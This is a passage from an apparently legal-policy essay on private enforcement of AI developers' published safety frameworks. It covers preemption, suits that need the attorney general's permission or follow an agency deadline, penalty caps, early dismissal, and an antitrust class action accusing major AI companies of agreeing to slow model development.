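The three areas do not clearly include a duty to comply with a framework, as distinct from a duty to publish it. A state could argue that it may let its residents enforce promises that federal law requires a developer to make. The developer would answer that Congress has already chosen the enforcers. It could also cite another clause, which preserves some state laws only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers about evaluating or releasing models.

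California plaintiffs might have a better argument under the UCL, because the bill preserves "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's supreme court allowed a UCL claim based on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed that law's private right of action. An advocacy group with a loss of its own could try a similar claim over the missing filter. Preemption would therefore remove many state duties but might not end private suits.

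### Private suits with a gatekeeper

Legislatures can also choose a rule between enforcement by officials alone and suits by anyone who wants to sue. The law professor Matthew Stephenson argued in 2005 that agencies should have more power to decide when private parties may enforce the laws those agencies administer. An agency knows how much enforcement it can do itself and can judge whether private suits would help or interfere. A legislature could apply this idea by requiring the advocacy group to get the attorney general's permission before suing over the filter.

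Requiring the attorney general's permission to sue would stop weak cases with little effort. It would be much less useful if the attorney general had ignored the breach for political reasons, since the same office could refuse permission. The law could require the office to explain a refusal in writing and let a judge review it, but that would add another dispute before the main one.

A second design lets a private party sue if the government doesn't act by a deadline. A worker who complains of discrimination to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can generally ask after 180 days for a letter that lets her sue. California's Private Attorneys General Act gives the state's labor agency about 65 days. An AI law could set a shorter period, such as 30 days. The attorney general would still have the first chance to act but couldn't block the case by doing nothing.

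The law could also limit who may sue by accrediting plaintiffs in advance, as the European Union does with consumer organizations. That would exclude fronts like the one the Trevor Law Group used. But an administration could refuse to accredit its critics, and accreditation wouldn't give a group the injury it needs to sue in federal court.

A cap on penalties would address a different risk, that a minor breach could ruin a developer. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would reach $365 million after a year, whether the developer had skipped an essential filter or left a small gap in a report. A legislature could set a lower daily rate for paperwork breaches and cap the total penalty for each broken promise. If the cap were too low, a rich developer could choose to pay it in order to release early.

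Early dismissal is especially promising here because the central question is simple. A rule could require the developer to give the judge the record of the promised test, under seal, within 30 days of the complaint. If the record showed that the filter had passed, the judge would dismiss the case. If the developer had no record, the judge would presume that it had skipped the test. This presumption would borrow the adverse inference from the Future of Life Institute's bill and apply it before any harm occurred.

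If an early ruling cut the cost of the citizen suit from $400,000 to $100,000, the group's average loss would fall from $120,000 to $30,000. The developer would save money too. The rule wouldn't work as well for vague promises, because no single document could settle whether the developer had kept them.

### A private suit against slowing down

Private plaintiffs can also sue to make developers less cautious. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI company, in federal court in Northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly. They say this violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal ban on agreements that restrain competition. They want an injunction and triple damages for a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

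The case centers on a September 12 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "industry-wide coordination" to slow AI progress. The leaders of the other companies publicly agreed with him the same day. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on such public statements and do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

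Several executives' endorsement of an essay is not obviously an agreement, since companies can share an opinion and still compete. But the plaintiffs also cite a working group that had allegedly been meeting since July and an OpenAI official's confirmation that three of the companies were already working together.

The plaintiffs say they are paying the same price for products that will improve more slowly. Levine (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the plaintiffs concede this effect has not yet appeared in the models on sale. They are suing over a future harm, as Tamlyn Hunt did, but their financial stake in a particular product gives them a better claim to standing than a resident who fears a disaster.

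Levine reports that, as of October 3, the four companies had received the complaint but not responded. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 23. The court does not appear to have ruled.

A safety motive may not be much of a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. The AI companies could reply that they were setting safety standards, which antitrust law often allows, not simply agreeing to compete less.

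AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" because it suspects the companies want protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on security risks. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies.

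*Buist* shows that private plaintiffs won't always favor safety, but it is a weaker argument against letting people enforce safety frameworks. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, as a developer would if it delayed its model to finish testing a filter. Private plaintiffs can already bring antitrust suits, so refusing them a similar right over safety would leave them better able to challenge too much caution than too little.

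The two kinds of suit could still conflict. If the developers in the San Francisco case settled by jointly accepting limits on new models, the subscribers could cite the settlement as further evidence of an illegal agreement. Limits that a judge imposed after a trial would be much harder to challenge, because the companies would not have agreed to them.
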